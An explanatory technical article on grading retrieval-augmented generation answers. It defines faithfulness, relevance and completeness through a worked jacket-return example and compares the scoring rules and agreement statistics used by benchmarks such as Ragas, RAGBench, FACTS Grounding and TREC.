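# Explainable grading of retrieval-augmented generation: how benchmarks score faithfulness and relevance, and where the scores fail

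## What is being graded when a RAG answer is graded?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives documents fetched for a question and writes its answer from them. Google's AI Overviews, the written answers above its search results, work this way, and so do many company chatbots. The documents are meant to keep the answer accurate and let readers check it, but a model can misread a good document, ignore it, or add details that appear nowhere in it. Developers therefore grade the answers, usually with an automatic *grader*, which is either a prompted language model or a smaller classifier trained for the job. Benchmarks test graders against *reference labels*, which the benchmark treats as correct, and some also require the grader to show the evidence for its grade.

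### From question to answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their system had two parts, which they trained together. A *retriever* turned the question into a vector, a long list of numbers, and compared it with the vectors of 21 million hundred-word chunks of Wikipedia. A *generator*, a language model called BART, then read each of the best-matching chunks (five or ten during training) alongside the question and produced an answer. Later developers often skip the joint training and paste the retrieved passages into the prompt of an ordinary language model. Es, James and colleagues (2023) described this as a workable shortcut in *Ragas*, their framework for grading RAG systems. The retrieved passages that reach the generator are the *context*.

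A bad answer can come from the retriever, which may fetch the wrong pages or too many of them, or from the generator, which may mishandle the right ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends grading the two parts separately as well as together, because the pattern of scores helps to locate the fault. For example, if an answer sticks to its context but doesn't help the user, the context may have covered too little. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reviewed 157 health-care studies and found that only 47 graded retrieval on its own and only 41 graded whether the evidence supported the answer.

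The main difficulty in grading RAG answers is that an answer can be correct even when the retrieved passages don't support it. This was already apparent in 2020, when a system built by Lewis and colleagues was tested on a set of real Google queries. It correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. The generator must have pieced those answers together from clues or drawn them from its training. Lewis and colleagues counted this as a strength, since a system that could only copy from its passages would have scored zero. But a test of whether the context supports the answer would fail any answer drawn from training, even a correct one.

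### A jacket, two passages and one answer

Suppose a buyer asks a shop's chatbot how long they have to return a jacket bought online, and who pays the postage. The retriever fetches two passages. Passage 1 reads: "Buyers may return online purchases within 30 days of delivery. Refunds go to the original card. Buyers cannot return sale items." Passage 2 reads: "The buyer pays return postage unless the item is faulty. Shops open at nine." The generator answers: "You have 30 days from delivery to return the jacket. You pay the postage unless it is faulty, and the refund arrives within five days."

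It looks like a good answer, and most of it is. But neither passage mentions five days.

*Context relevance* is how much of the retrieved context helps to answer the question. Here the return window and the postage rule help, while the opening hours and the original card don't. Two careful people could disagree about the rule on sale items, because the buyer didn't mention a sale, but the 30-day return window doesn't help if the jacket was in one.

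*Faithfulness* is whether the context supports what the answer contains. The usual unit is the *claim*, a single statement that a judge can check on its own. This answer makes three claims, about the 30 days, the postage and the five-day refund. The passages support the first two. Passage 1 covers where the refund goes but not when, so the third claim is unsupported.

*Answer relevance* is whether the answer addresses the question. Es and colleagues deliberately leave truth out of their definition and penalize only incomplete or redundant answers. "You have 90 days and the shop pays the postage" would therefore be highly relevant to the buyer's question, even though both claims are false.

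*Completeness* is how much of the relevant information the answer includes. *RAGBench* (Friel, Belyi and Sanyal, 2024), a benchmark for RAG graders, measures it as the share of the relevant text in the context that the answer uses. The jacket answer is complete only if the sale rule counts as irrelevant, so any doubt about relevance is also a doubt about completeness. This kind of measure also does not account for information the retriever missed. If a third page gave loyal customers 60 days and the retriever never fetched it, the score would not change.

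*Correctness* is whether the answer is true, whatever the context contains. Grading it requires a known right answer or some other check outside the passages. If the shop cut its return window to 14 days last week and passage 1 is out of date, the first claim is faithful but false. The third claim is unfaithful, but it is still true if the shop does send refunds within five days.

### Faithful and false, true and unfaithful

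Both kinds of mismatch occur in real systems. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC technology podcast, published a blog post ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota championship he had invented. When he asked Google a day later who the best hot-dog-eating technology journalists were, its answer listed him first and cited his win, according to *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a 2026 New York Times article reprinted in the Miami Herald. The claim about the championship matched its source but was false.

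Vaibhav Adlakha and colleagues describe the opposite case in *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 a passage and the question "Where are One Direction from?" The model answered London, which matched the reference answer, and then added the Irish town of Mullingar. Adlakha and colleagues accept the addition as correct, although the passage did not support it.

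Oumi, a company that sells technology for building graders, tested Google's AI Overviews on 1,609 factual queries (Webb, 2026, *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*). About 39% of the Overviews were correct with every claim supported by the cited pages, 52% were correct but contained at least one unsupported claim, and 9% were incorrect. Part of the gap between correctness and support comes from the definitions. Correctness covered only the fact that the query asked for, while support covered every claim, so any extra detail could leave a correct Overview with an unsupported claim. Part of the gap may also arise because Oumi's grader read only the text fragments that Google cited, and Webb concedes that Google's model may have read more. The 52% is therefore best read as the share of all Overviews that gave the right answer but included claims a reader could not confirm from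 the cited fragments, which is a little different from the share in which the model made something up.

Researchers disagree about whether a true but unsupported claim should count as a fault, and the disagreement predates RAG grading. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had people mark the unsupported parts of one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. One article covered a London mayoral race without giving the year, and a model's summary correctly added "2016". Maynez and colleagues called such additions factual hallucinations and argued for tolerating them where they make a better summary. But over 90% of the material that the summarizers in their study added from outside the article was wrong, which makes that policy risky.

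Models have improved enormously since then, so the 90% figure is out of date. The case for strictness in RAG rests instead on the purpose of the context, which is to justify the answer. Oumi's chief executive, Manos Koukoumidis, asked in the Miami Herald article, "Even when the answer is true, how can you know it is true?" That argument seems decisive for a refund policy but less convincing for a passing remark that Paris is in France, and Oumi's newer grader has a separate label for common knowledge.

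### "According to the source"

The current faithfulness test owes most to *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, by Hannah Rashkin and colleagues, which first circulated in 2021. To test *attribution*, a judge puts "According to the source" in front of a statement and asks whether an ordinary reader who has the source would agree with the result. "According to the shop's pages, you have 30 days from delivery to return the jacket" passes, but "According to the shop's pages, the refund arrives within five days" does not. The judge must first be able to understand the statement, using the conversation to fill in pronouns and omissions. For example, in "You pay the postage unless it is faulty", the judge needs to know that "it" means the jacket.

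Under this frame, judges must ignore their own knowledge. They must fail the refund claim even if they know that the shop pays refunds in five days, and pass the hot-dog championship claim even if they know that the championship is a hoax.

Other writers call the same quality groundedness, adherence, support or factual consistency. Friel and colleagues use "adherence" and treat it as a synonym for faithfulness, groundedness and attribution. But the tests that go by these names are often not interchangeable. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used a grading tool called DeepEval, which defines faithfulness as the absence of claims that contradict the context. The systems scored between 0.893 and 0.902 with retrieved passages. The score rose to 0.978 with no passages, because there was nothing for a claim to contradict. The jacket answer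 would get full marks under this definition, since no passage contradicts its claim that refunds take five days. That claim fails under the definition of Es and colleagues, which requires that a claim can be inferred from the context.

*Orbit AI* (2026), a study of question-answering agents for businesses, takes a third approach, checking answers against the retrieved evidence and fixed lists of expected and forbidden values. It describes the result as a proxy that does not assess every statement. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) found that the phrase "attribution metric" covers three different tests: whether a passage is the one a sentence came from, whether cited evidence supports a generated sentence, and whether evidence supports a short, edited factual claim. A grader that is good at one of these may be poor at another, so a faithfulness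 score means little unless the reader knows which test produced it.

### Measuring agreement

Researchers evaluate a grader by comparing its grades with reference labels from human judges or a stronger model. The choice of statistic matters because faulty answers are rare in most benchmarks. In RAGBench's datasets, between 1% and 20% of the answers contain unsupported material.

In a hypothetical set of 100 answers, 10 contain an unsupported claim. One grader passes all 100, which makes it useless. A second grader catches 8 of the 10 but also wrongly flags 18 of the 90 sound answers.

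| Statistic | Passes everything | Catches 8 of 10, with 18 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| F1, counting faulty answers | 0 | 0.44 |
| F1, counting sound answers | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.35 |

*Accuracy* is the share of all grades that match the reference labels. The useless grader scores higher on it, 90% to 80%. On the RAGBench datasets with the lowest error rates, about 1%, it would score 99%.

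*Balanced accuracy* corrects this by averaging the grader's success rate on faulty answers with its success rate on sound ones. The useless grader gets 0% of the faulty answers right and 100% of the sound ones, so it scores 50%, the same as tossing a coin. The second grader gets 80% of each right, so it scores 80%.

*F1* combines two rates for one chosen class. If the class is "faulty", precision is the share of the grader's alarms that are right (8 of 26) and recall is the share of faulty answers that it catches (8 of 10). F1 is their harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either rate is low:

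$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{hits}}{2 \times \text{hits} + \text{false alarms} + \text{misses}} = \frac{16}{16 + 18 + 2} \approx 0.44$$

F1 depends on which class is treated as positive. If sound answers are the positive class, the useless grader scores 0.95, higher than the useful one. A reader therefore can't tell whether an F1 of 0.95 for faithfulness is excellent or worthless without knowing which class it refers to.

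*Cohen's kappa* is the gain in agreement over chance, divided by the largest possible gain. The second grader agrees with the labels on 80 answers of 100. It flags 26% of answers and the labels mark 10% as faulty, so two graders flagging answers at random at those rates would agree 0.26 × 0.10 + 0.74 × 0.90 = 69.2% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.692) / (1 − 0.692), or about 0.35. Kappa also depends on how common errors are. If half the test set were faulty and the grader still judged 80% of each class correctly, its kappa would be 0.60.

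Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that balanced accuracy is the right choice when the purpose is to compare systems. Let *x* be the true share of faulty answers from some system. A grader that catches a fraction *TPR* of the faulty answers and raises false alarms on a fraction *FPR* of the sound ones will report a share of

$$y = \text{TPR} \cdot x + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - x)$$

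Subtracting the expression for one system from the same expression for another gives a reported gap equal to the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR, which is twice the balanced accuracy minus one. For the second grader in the table, this multiplier is 0.6. If one RAG system gives faulty answers 10% of the time and another 20%, the reported rates will be 26% and 32%. Both are far too high, and the gap shrinks from ten percentage points to six, but the order is correct.

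In Collot and colleagues' worked example, 8.3% of 1,000 responses violate a rule. Judge A catches 76% of the violations and clears 85% of the acceptable responses, while Judge B catches 57% and clears 92%. B has higher accuracy (0.90 to 0.85) and a higher F1, but A has higher balanced accuracy (0.81 to 0.75). Collot and colleagues call A the better judge, and the algebra supports that for comparing systems. The choice is less obvious for a team that must read every flagged answer by hand, because A finds 16 more violations than B but also raises 64 more false alarms.

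Many graders return a number instead of a yes or no, and *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well those numbers separate good answers from bad. It is the chance that a randomly chosen faithful answer scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one. If two faithful answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two unfaithful ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the faithful answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Ding and colleagues found that one scorer, a model trained to decide whether one text follows from another, reached an AUROC of 0.90 on a dataset of short answers and 0.53 on one of long answers.

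*Kendall's tau* compares two rankings of the same items. It is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed ones give −1. If human judges rank four RAG systems A, B, C, D and a grader ranks them A, C, B, D, they agree on five of the six pairs, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. When Ding and colleagues ranked eight automatic scorers by AUROC on those same two datasets, tau between the two rankings was −0.64. Of the 28 pairs of scorers, 23 changed order, and the scorer that ranked first on the short answers ranked last on the long ones.

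## How do graders turn an answer into a faithfulness score?

Some graders give one verdict on the whole answer. Others split it into sentences or claims, check each one against the context and combine the results. The jacket answer's only fault is the unsupported five-day refund, but its score can range from 0 to 1 depending on the procedure.

### One verdict on the whole answer

The simplest grader is a language model that is given the context, the question and the answer, and prompted to decide whether the context supports everything in the answer. Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark uses such verdicts to rank language models. Each of its 1,719 test items contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), a request that calls for a long response, and an instruction to use only the document. The benchmark has no retriever, so it tests only how a model handles a document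 it already has.

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) described the first version of the benchmark. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025) kept the test items but replaced the judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 now each read the document, the request and the response. A judge calls the response accurate if every claim in it is supported or needs no support. A single unsupported claim that carries information makes the whole response inaccurate. Each judge's score for a model is the percentage of the model's responses that the judge calls accurate, and the benchmark score is the average of the two percentages.

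A model could pass this test with a vague answer. Asked to summarize why revenue fell in the third quarter, it could reply, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The financial report supports that reply, but the reply gives no reason for the fall. So the judges also check whether a response addresses the request, and they mark it inaccurate if it doesn't. In the first version, this check lowered scores by 1% to 5%.

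The benchmark uses more than one judge because models tend to score their own writing higher. The judges in the first version, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were also on the leaderboard. Models rated their own responses 3.23% higher on average than other models' responses. Averaging the judges' scores reduces this bias but can't remove it, since a Gemini model still gets half its score from a Gemini judge.

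The judge's verdicts depend heavily on how its prompt is worded. Jacovi and colleagues tested seven prompts on about 400 responses with reference labels. When asked simply for one verdict, GPT-4o passed 94% of the responses that contained unsupported claims. When prompted to label each sentence and quote the evidence, it passed only 32% of them, but it also failed 17% of the fully supported ones, up from 1%. So even a grader that reports one verdict may do better if it checks the answer piece by piece.

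### Splitting the answer into claims

Es and colleagues built the pieces into the score itself. Their Ragas procedure has three steps:

1. The grader receives the question and the answer, and writes one or more short statements for each sentence of the answer.
2. The grader receives the context and the list of statements. For each one it writes a brief explanation and then answers yes or no: does the context support it?
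3. Faithfulness is the number of supported statements divided by the number of all statements:

$$F = \frac{|V|}{|S|}$$

Step 1 requires the question because answers can depend on it for their meaning. For example, no one can check the answer "Thirty days" without knowing from the question what lasts thirty days.

A grader might split the jacket answer into four claims: the buyer has 30 days from delivery, the buyer pays the postage if the jacket is not faulty, the buyer doesn't pay it if the jacket is faulty, and the refund arrives within five days. The passages support three of the four, so faithfulness is 0.75. If the grader counts the two postage claims as one, there are three claims and the same answer scores 2/3, or 0.67.

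Ispas, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, run a similar procedure on small open models, but use ordinary code instead of the model for the arithmetic. One prompt splits the answer into statements, another labels them, and the code collects the labels and computes the ratio. The code either finds the labels by matching a text pattern or forces the model to write in a fixed format by blocking every token that would break the format. The fixed format helped Llama 3 8B, but the other models did better with pattern matching.

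An answer with four claims can only score 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so two answers can easily tie. When the task is to pick the more faithful of two answers, Ispas and colleagues report a worst case that counts every tie as a mistake, a best case that counts every tie as a success, and a middle figure that gives each tie half a point.

Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *RagChecker*, split a known right answer as well as the generated one. A language model extracts the claims from both texts, and a checker tests whether a given text entails a given claim, meaning that the claim follows from the text. Faithfulness is again the share of the generated answer's claims that the retrieved passages entail. The right answer then makes it possible to sort the remaining claims. An unsupported claim counts as *self-knowledge* if the right answer contains it and as *hallucination* if it doesn't, so

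$$\text{faithfulness} + \text{self-knowledge} + \text{hallucination} = 1$$

RagChecker also picks out claims that are faithful but wrong. If passage 1 is out of date, the 30-day claim counts towards both faithfulness and *noise sensitivity*, the share of claims that are wrong because the generator relied on a misleading passage.

This sorting depends on how complete the right answer is. Suppose the shop does pay refunds within five days, but the right answer leaves that out because the buyer hadn't asked. RagChecker would then count a true claim as a hallucination. Because the method requires a right answer, it also works only on test questions, whereas Ragas can grade a chatbot's live conversations.

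### Entailment models and small trained graders

An *entailment model*, also called a natural language inference model, can do the checking step instead of a large language model. It takes two texts and estimates whether the first implies the second. Many of these models choose among three labels. With passage 2 as the first text, "The buyer pays return postage unless the item is faulty" gets *entailment*, "The buyer pays return postage even for faulty items" gets *contradiction*, and "The refund arrives within five days" gets *neutral*.

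The grader's builder must decide how to score neutral claims, which fail under Es and colleagues' definition but pass under DeepEval's. The builder must also decide how much text to compare at once. Each of the shop's passages covers only half of the sentence "You have 30 days and you pay the postage", so neither entails it. The grader has to join the passages or split the sentence.

Developers can also train a small model for the whole job. Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues (2023), in *ARES*, train three graders, one each for context relevance, faithfulness and answer relevance. Since human labels are expensive, they manufacture the training data:

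1. A language model reads passages from the developer's own documents and writes a question and an answer for each. The pipeline discards any question that doesn't retrieve its own passage as the top result.
2. These answers serve as the faithful examples. For the unfaithful ones, the pipeline pairs a passage with an answer to some other passage, or asks the language model for an answer that contradicts the passage.
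3. A model called DeBERTa-v3-Large learns to tell the two groups apart. It then gives one yes or no to each new combination of question, passage and answer.

ARES uses the share of yeses in a sample as the RAG system's raw score, then corrects it using 150 or more human-labeled examples. The jacket answer would be hard for this grader to judge because it is right except for a small addition, the refund time. The unfaithful examples in the grader's training are answers that either belong to a different passage or contradict their own passage.

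Friel and colleagues also use DeBERTa for their RAGBench grader, but they train one model for all the metrics. They start from a version already trained on entailment and add three small output layers, or *heads*. One head estimates which context tokens are relevant to the question, another estimates which context tokens the answer used, and the third estimates which answer tokens the context supports. The model produces all the scores in a single pass and has about 400 million parameters, far fewer than prompted graders usually have.

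The RAGBench grader marks a span of text as supported when the probability passes 0.5, so a developer can see which parts of an answer lack support. But the training labels apply to whole sentences, and Friel and colleagues copy each sentence's label onto all its tokens. A grader trained this way would probably mark the entire second sentence of the jacket answer as unsupported, even though the postage rule in it is supported. Like FACTS Grounding, RAGBench counts an answer as supported only if every part of it has support.

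Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, publishes another trained grader, the Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM). It returns a number between 0 and 1 for how well a source text supports a generated text. Jacovi and colleagues note that some specialized classifiers can read only short contexts, and some can't do the reasoning that harder claims require.

### Checking the citations

Some RAG systems cite passages after each sentence, which lets a grader test the sentence against the passage it cites. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of shared tests backed by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, graded systems this way in its 2024 RAG track. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, describe the scale, which both human judges and GPT-4o applied:

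- *Full support* (weight 1): the passage supports all the information in the sentence.
- *Partial support* (weight 0.5): the passage supports some of it.
- *No support* (weight 0): the passage supports none of it. A sentence without a citation falls here automatically.

Two scores use these weights. *Weighted precision* divides their sum by the number of citations judged, and *weighted recall* divides the same sum by the number of sentences in the answer. In Thakur and colleagues' worked example, an answer has three sentences. The first has a citation that partially supports it, the second has one that fully supports it, and the third has none:

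$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.5 + 1}{2} = 0.75 \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{0.5 + 1}{3} = 0.5$$

If the jacket answer cites passage 1 for its first sentence and passage 2 for its second, the first gets full support and the second gets partial support. Precision and recall are then both 1.5/2, or 0.75. If the generator had left the second sentence uncited, precision would have risen to 1 and recall fallen to 0.5. A system can therefore raise its precision by citing passages only for sentences they clearly support, but measuring recall exposes this because it also counts the uncited sentences.

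Systems could cite up to 20 passages per sentence, but the budget only covered judging the first. As a result, precision and recall are equal whenever every sentence has a citation. A sentence that needs two passages, such as "You have 30 days and you pay the postage", gets partial support at best, even if it cites both. Precision is meant to penalize excessive citation, but a system loses nothing by adding 19 useless citations after a good one.

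### Combining the verdicts

The jacket answer gets the following scores when the grader makes no mistakes.

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All or nothing (FACTS Grounding, RAGBench) | One claim lacks support | 0 |
| Strict sentences | 1 of 2 sentences has full support | 0.5 |
| Claims, postage rule kept whole | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |
| Claims, postage rule split in two | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| Sentences with half credit (TREC) | (1 + 0.5) / 2 | 0.75 |
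| Only contradictions fail (DeepEval) | No claim contradicts a passage | 1 |

The two scores of 0.75 match by coincidence. If the second sentence had contained two more unsupported claims, the claim score would have dropped to 3 of 6, or 0.5. The half-credit score would have stayed at 0.75, because the sentence would still have partial support.

Graders then combine the scores of many answers into one figure for the system, which can hide how unsupported claims are spread across the answers. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers of ten claims each, and 50 of the 1,000 claims lack support. Its average faithfulness is 0.95 whether half of the answers contain one unsupported claim each, or five answers are entirely unsupported and the other 95 are fully supported.

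If instead each claim has support with probability *p*, independently of the others, the share of *n*-claim answers with at least one unsupported claim is

$$1 - p^n$$

If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being supported (*p* = 0.95), the chance of at least one unsupported claim is 40% in a ten-claim answer and 64% in a twenty-claim answer. Long answers therefore score much worse under an all-or-nothing rule than under an average of claims. FACTS Grounding uses an all-or-nothing rule, and the best score that Cheng and colleagues reported was 74.2%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges found that about a quarter of its responses had at least one unsupported claim or failed to address the request, but nearly all the claims in a typical response may still have been supported.

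The overall score also depends on whether the average is over answers or over claims. If one answer has 2 claims, both supported, and another has 18 claims, 9 of them supported, the average of the two answers' scores is 0.75. Pooling the claims gives 11 of 20, or 0.55.

### How splitting goes wrong

A claim-based score counts every unsupported claim against the generator, but splitting the answer into claims can itself introduce errors. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a false sentence that calls the English mathematician Charles Babbage a French mathematician, philosopher and food critic. A poor splitter may return only "Charles Babbage was a mathematician", which omits all the falsehoods. It may add "Charles Babbage was a dancer", which the sentence never claimed. Or it may leave "a philosopher and food critic" in one piece,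 so that a true claim and a false one receive a single verdict.

Language models now seem to rarely invent claims when they extract them from a response. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors hand-checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 responses. All but one were true to the response, and the model had missed only three claims. It more often lost context. 13 of the claims didn't make sense alone, for example because they contained a pronoun with nothing to refer to, and a grader can't check a claim like "It is faulty" if nothing shows what "it" is.

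Some missing context does no harm, so *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) measures how much the omissions affect the verdict. Its own splitter, Claimify, flags a sentence if the surrounding text doesn't settle which of several plausible meanings is right. That seems better than guessing, since a wrong guess would produce a checkable claim that the answer never made.

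A dropped qualifier can change a verdict in either direction. If a splitter turns "You pay the postage unless it is faulty" into "You pay the postage", a strict grader will fail the claim because passage 2 makes an exception, and the answer loses a point for the splitter's mistake. *The Warrant Gap (2026)* uses a splitting prompt that requires every name, number, date, place and qualifier to appear in at least one piece. In one variant, the grader then checks each piece again alongside the full original claim.

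The generator may also drop the qualifier, and splitting does little to expose that. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, gave two models reference material that covered only parts of a three-part question and told them to use nothing else. They rarely added new facts, but they sometimes overstated the material. For example, "most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5". That answer is already a single claim, so the grader can't split it further and has to notice that "most" is missing.

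Splitting claims too little causes the opposite problem, letting errors through. *CREDENCE* (2026), a study of claim splitting for fact-checking, describes how an entailment model can accept a three-part claim even though the evidence contradicts one part, because it strongly supports the other two. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found the same pattern in its error analysis, where unsplit multi-part statements got credit on partial evidence.

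Splitting fixes this only if a single refuted part is enough to reject the whole claim. A majority vote over the three parts would accept the claim again, two to one. *CREDENCE* describes this problem but states its own rule inconsistently, once as a majority vote and once as a policy of rejecting any claim with a refuted part.

Many sentences in a chatbot's reply make no claim about the documents, but a splitter may turn them into claims anyway. Mohammadi ran a 2026 version of Ragas on 20 answers, five of which he had judged free of unsupported claims. Ragas scored all 20 below 1. It counted "I don't have that information" as unsupported, although admitting a gap was often the right response to these questions. It also counted advice and arithmetic on figures in the material as unsupported. If only a score of 1 counts as a pass, Ragas agreed with Mohammadi on 15 of the 20 answers, the same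 as a grader that fails everything. The sample is tiny, and one person labeled it.

One of the FACTS Grounding prompts has a separate label for sentences that need no support, such as greetings, opinions and disclaimers. This label is enough for an all-or-nothing verdict, because such sentences can't make the response fail. If the score is a ratio, the grader must also decide whether and how to count them. For example, if the jacket answer ended with "Happy shopping!", its score of 0.75 on four claims would stay the same if the grader left the greeting out, rise to 0.8 if it counted the greeting as supported, and fall to 0.6 if it counted the greeting as unsupported.

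### How much the splitting method changes the score

Wanner and colleagues found that the same texts got different scores when they changed only the splitter, the method that divides a text into claims. The texts were biographies of 500 people by each of 12 language models. The score was FActScore, the percentage of a text's claims that a knowledge source such as Wikipedia supports. The splitters included several prompts from earlier papers, a grammar-based parser, and a new prompt whose examples split sentences into claims that each state one property of a thing or one relation between two things.

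This is partly because the splitters produced very different numbers of claims. Counting only claims that the original sentence actually made, the average ranged from 20.0 per biography with one earlier prompt to 42.3 with the new one. Suppose a biography contains one unsupported claim that no splitter divides further. The biography scores 0.95 if it is split into 20 claims and 0.98 if it is split into 42, so the apparent error rate roughly halves.

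Wanner and colleagues consider a splitter better when it produces more claims, as long as the original sentence supports them. This rewards thoroughness, but it would also reward repeating the same claim. Later work measures coverage and repetition separately. *DecMetrics* (2025) estimates whether the pieces together cover the original claim, and *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* scores both coverage and uniqueness. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) argues that any fixed splitting rule may struggle because some sentences contain far more facts than others.

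Other experiments found much smaller effects. *MiniCheck* (2024) split claims into two to four smaller facts each and accepted a claim only if the document supported all of them. GPT-4's performance barely changed, and smaller graders had mixed results. Because splitting required two to four times as many checks, *MiniCheck* advises against it until it brings a clear gain in accuracy. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compared extracting claims sentence by sentence with extracting them from the whole answer at once, and found similar overall F1. Working by sentence was more likely to catch small, local errors, and it let the grader trace each bad claim to its sentence.

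These results can be reconciled because *MiniCheck* and the retromorphic-testing study measured yes-or-no verdicts, while FActScore is a ratio. Under a strict verdict, one unsupported claim fails the answer however many supported claims it contains, whereas in a ratio each additional supported claim reduces the effect of the unsupported one. So how an answer is split into claims probably matters most to people who report average faithfulness, as Ragas users do.

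But strict verdicts are more likely to wrongly fail a faithful answer when it is split into more claims. If the grader wrongly fails 2% of supported claims and its mistakes are independent, a perfectly faithful answer will fail 33% of the time when split into 20 claims and 55% of the time when split into 40.

Splitting may also help only when each piece comes with its own evidence. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), F1 on one fact-checking dataset rose by 0.06 when the grader received separate evidence for each part of a claim. Repeating the whole claim's evidence for every part made almost no difference, and on another dataset splitting lowered F1 by 0.07. Ragas gives the grader the same context for every claim, which seems closer to the setup that didn't help. But the paper tested single claims from fact-checking datasets, and splitting may help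 more with a chatbot's long answer.

### Methods in use in 2026

The Ragas ratio remains common. *A Comparative Study of Language Models for Khmer Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering* (Ros, Pov et al., 2026) used it to compare five generators on 200 questions about Cambodian telecom documents, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and found faithfulness scores from 0.556 to 0.859. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) adapted the ratio to Romanian, with Gemini models as graders, and reports that the best grader reached 96% agreement with human judges. The formula has not changed since 2023, but the model that splits the answer into claims and checks them has, so Ragas scores from different studies may not be comparable.

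FACTS Grounding still judges each answer as a whole, and *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* used DeepEval's contradiction test in May 2026. Entailment models are also still in use, but they have become larger. The one in *CREDENCE* is a version of Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, about twenty times the size of RAGBench's DeBERTa.

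## How is relevance scored, and why is it harder?

A faithfulness grader takes claims from the answer and looks for support in the context. Relevance is harder to score because the grader must first determine what the question calls for. Some methods measure how much of the context helps answer the question. Others grade whole passages, try to guess the question from the answer, or check the answer against a list of facts it should contain.

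### The useful share of the context

RAGBench uses a set of scores that Friel and colleagues call TRACe. For each retrieved document *d*, a grader marks the text that would help to answer the question, *R*, and the text that the generator used, *U*. Adding up lengths over all the documents gives three scores:

$$\text{relevance} = \frac{\sum_i \text{Len}(R_i)}{\sum_i \text{Len}(d_i)} \qquad \text{utilization} = \frac{\sum_i \text{Len}(U_i)}{\sum_i \text{Len}(d_i)}$$

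$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_i \text{Len}(R_i \cap U_i)}{\sum_i \text{Len}(R_i)}$$

The fourth TRACe score is adherence.

The jacket context has five sentences. The sentences on the return window and the postage rule are clearly relevant, and the answer uses only those two. Relevance is 2/5, or 0.4, utilization is also 0.4, and completeness is 2/2, or 1. If the sentence on sale items also counts as relevant, relevance rises to 0.6 and completeness falls to 2/3, or 0.67. This one debatable judgment raises the retriever's score and lowers the generator's, even though their outputs are the same.

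The graders' instructions don't settle that judgment. Friel and colleagues tell GPT-4 to include every useful sentence but omit any whose removal wouldn't affect someone's ability to answer. Without the sale rule, a person could still answer the buyer, though perhaps wrongly. The removal test also fails when passages repeat each other. If two passages both give the 30-day window, either could be removed without affecting the answer, so a grader applying the test literally would omit both. Es and colleagues score context relevance in Ragas as the same ratio of sentences, and they call the sentences they count "crucial". But under their prompt, a sentence counts if it "can potentially help", a looser standard that the sale rule easily meets.

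The relevance score also depends on the unit of length. Friel and colleagues count sentences for their reference labels, but their formulas allow tokens or characters. The two plainly relevant sentences in the jacket context contain 20 of its 35 words, so relevance by word count would be 0.57.

Reading the three scores together helps locate a fault. The table follows Friel and colleagues' diagnoses and adds the combinations they leave out.

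| Relevance | Utilization | Completeness | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | High | The retriever fetched too much, but the generator found the useful part |
| Low | Low | Low | The retriever fetched too much, and the generator missed useful text |
| High | Low | Low | The generator left most of the useful text unused |
| Medium | Medium | Low | The generator drew on the wrong sentences |
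| Low | High | High or low | The generator put a lot of irrelevant text into the answer |
| High | High | High | No fault that these scores can detect |

Relevance (*r*) and utilization (*u*) limit the possible values of completeness, which must lie between (*r* + *u* − 1)/*r* and *u*/*r*. With relevance at 0.8 and utilization at 0.2, completeness can't exceed 0.25. Friel and colleagues warn that completeness can be low even when relevance and utilization are both high, but its minimum rises as they rise. The minimum is 0.33 when both are 0.6 and 0.89 when both are 0.9.

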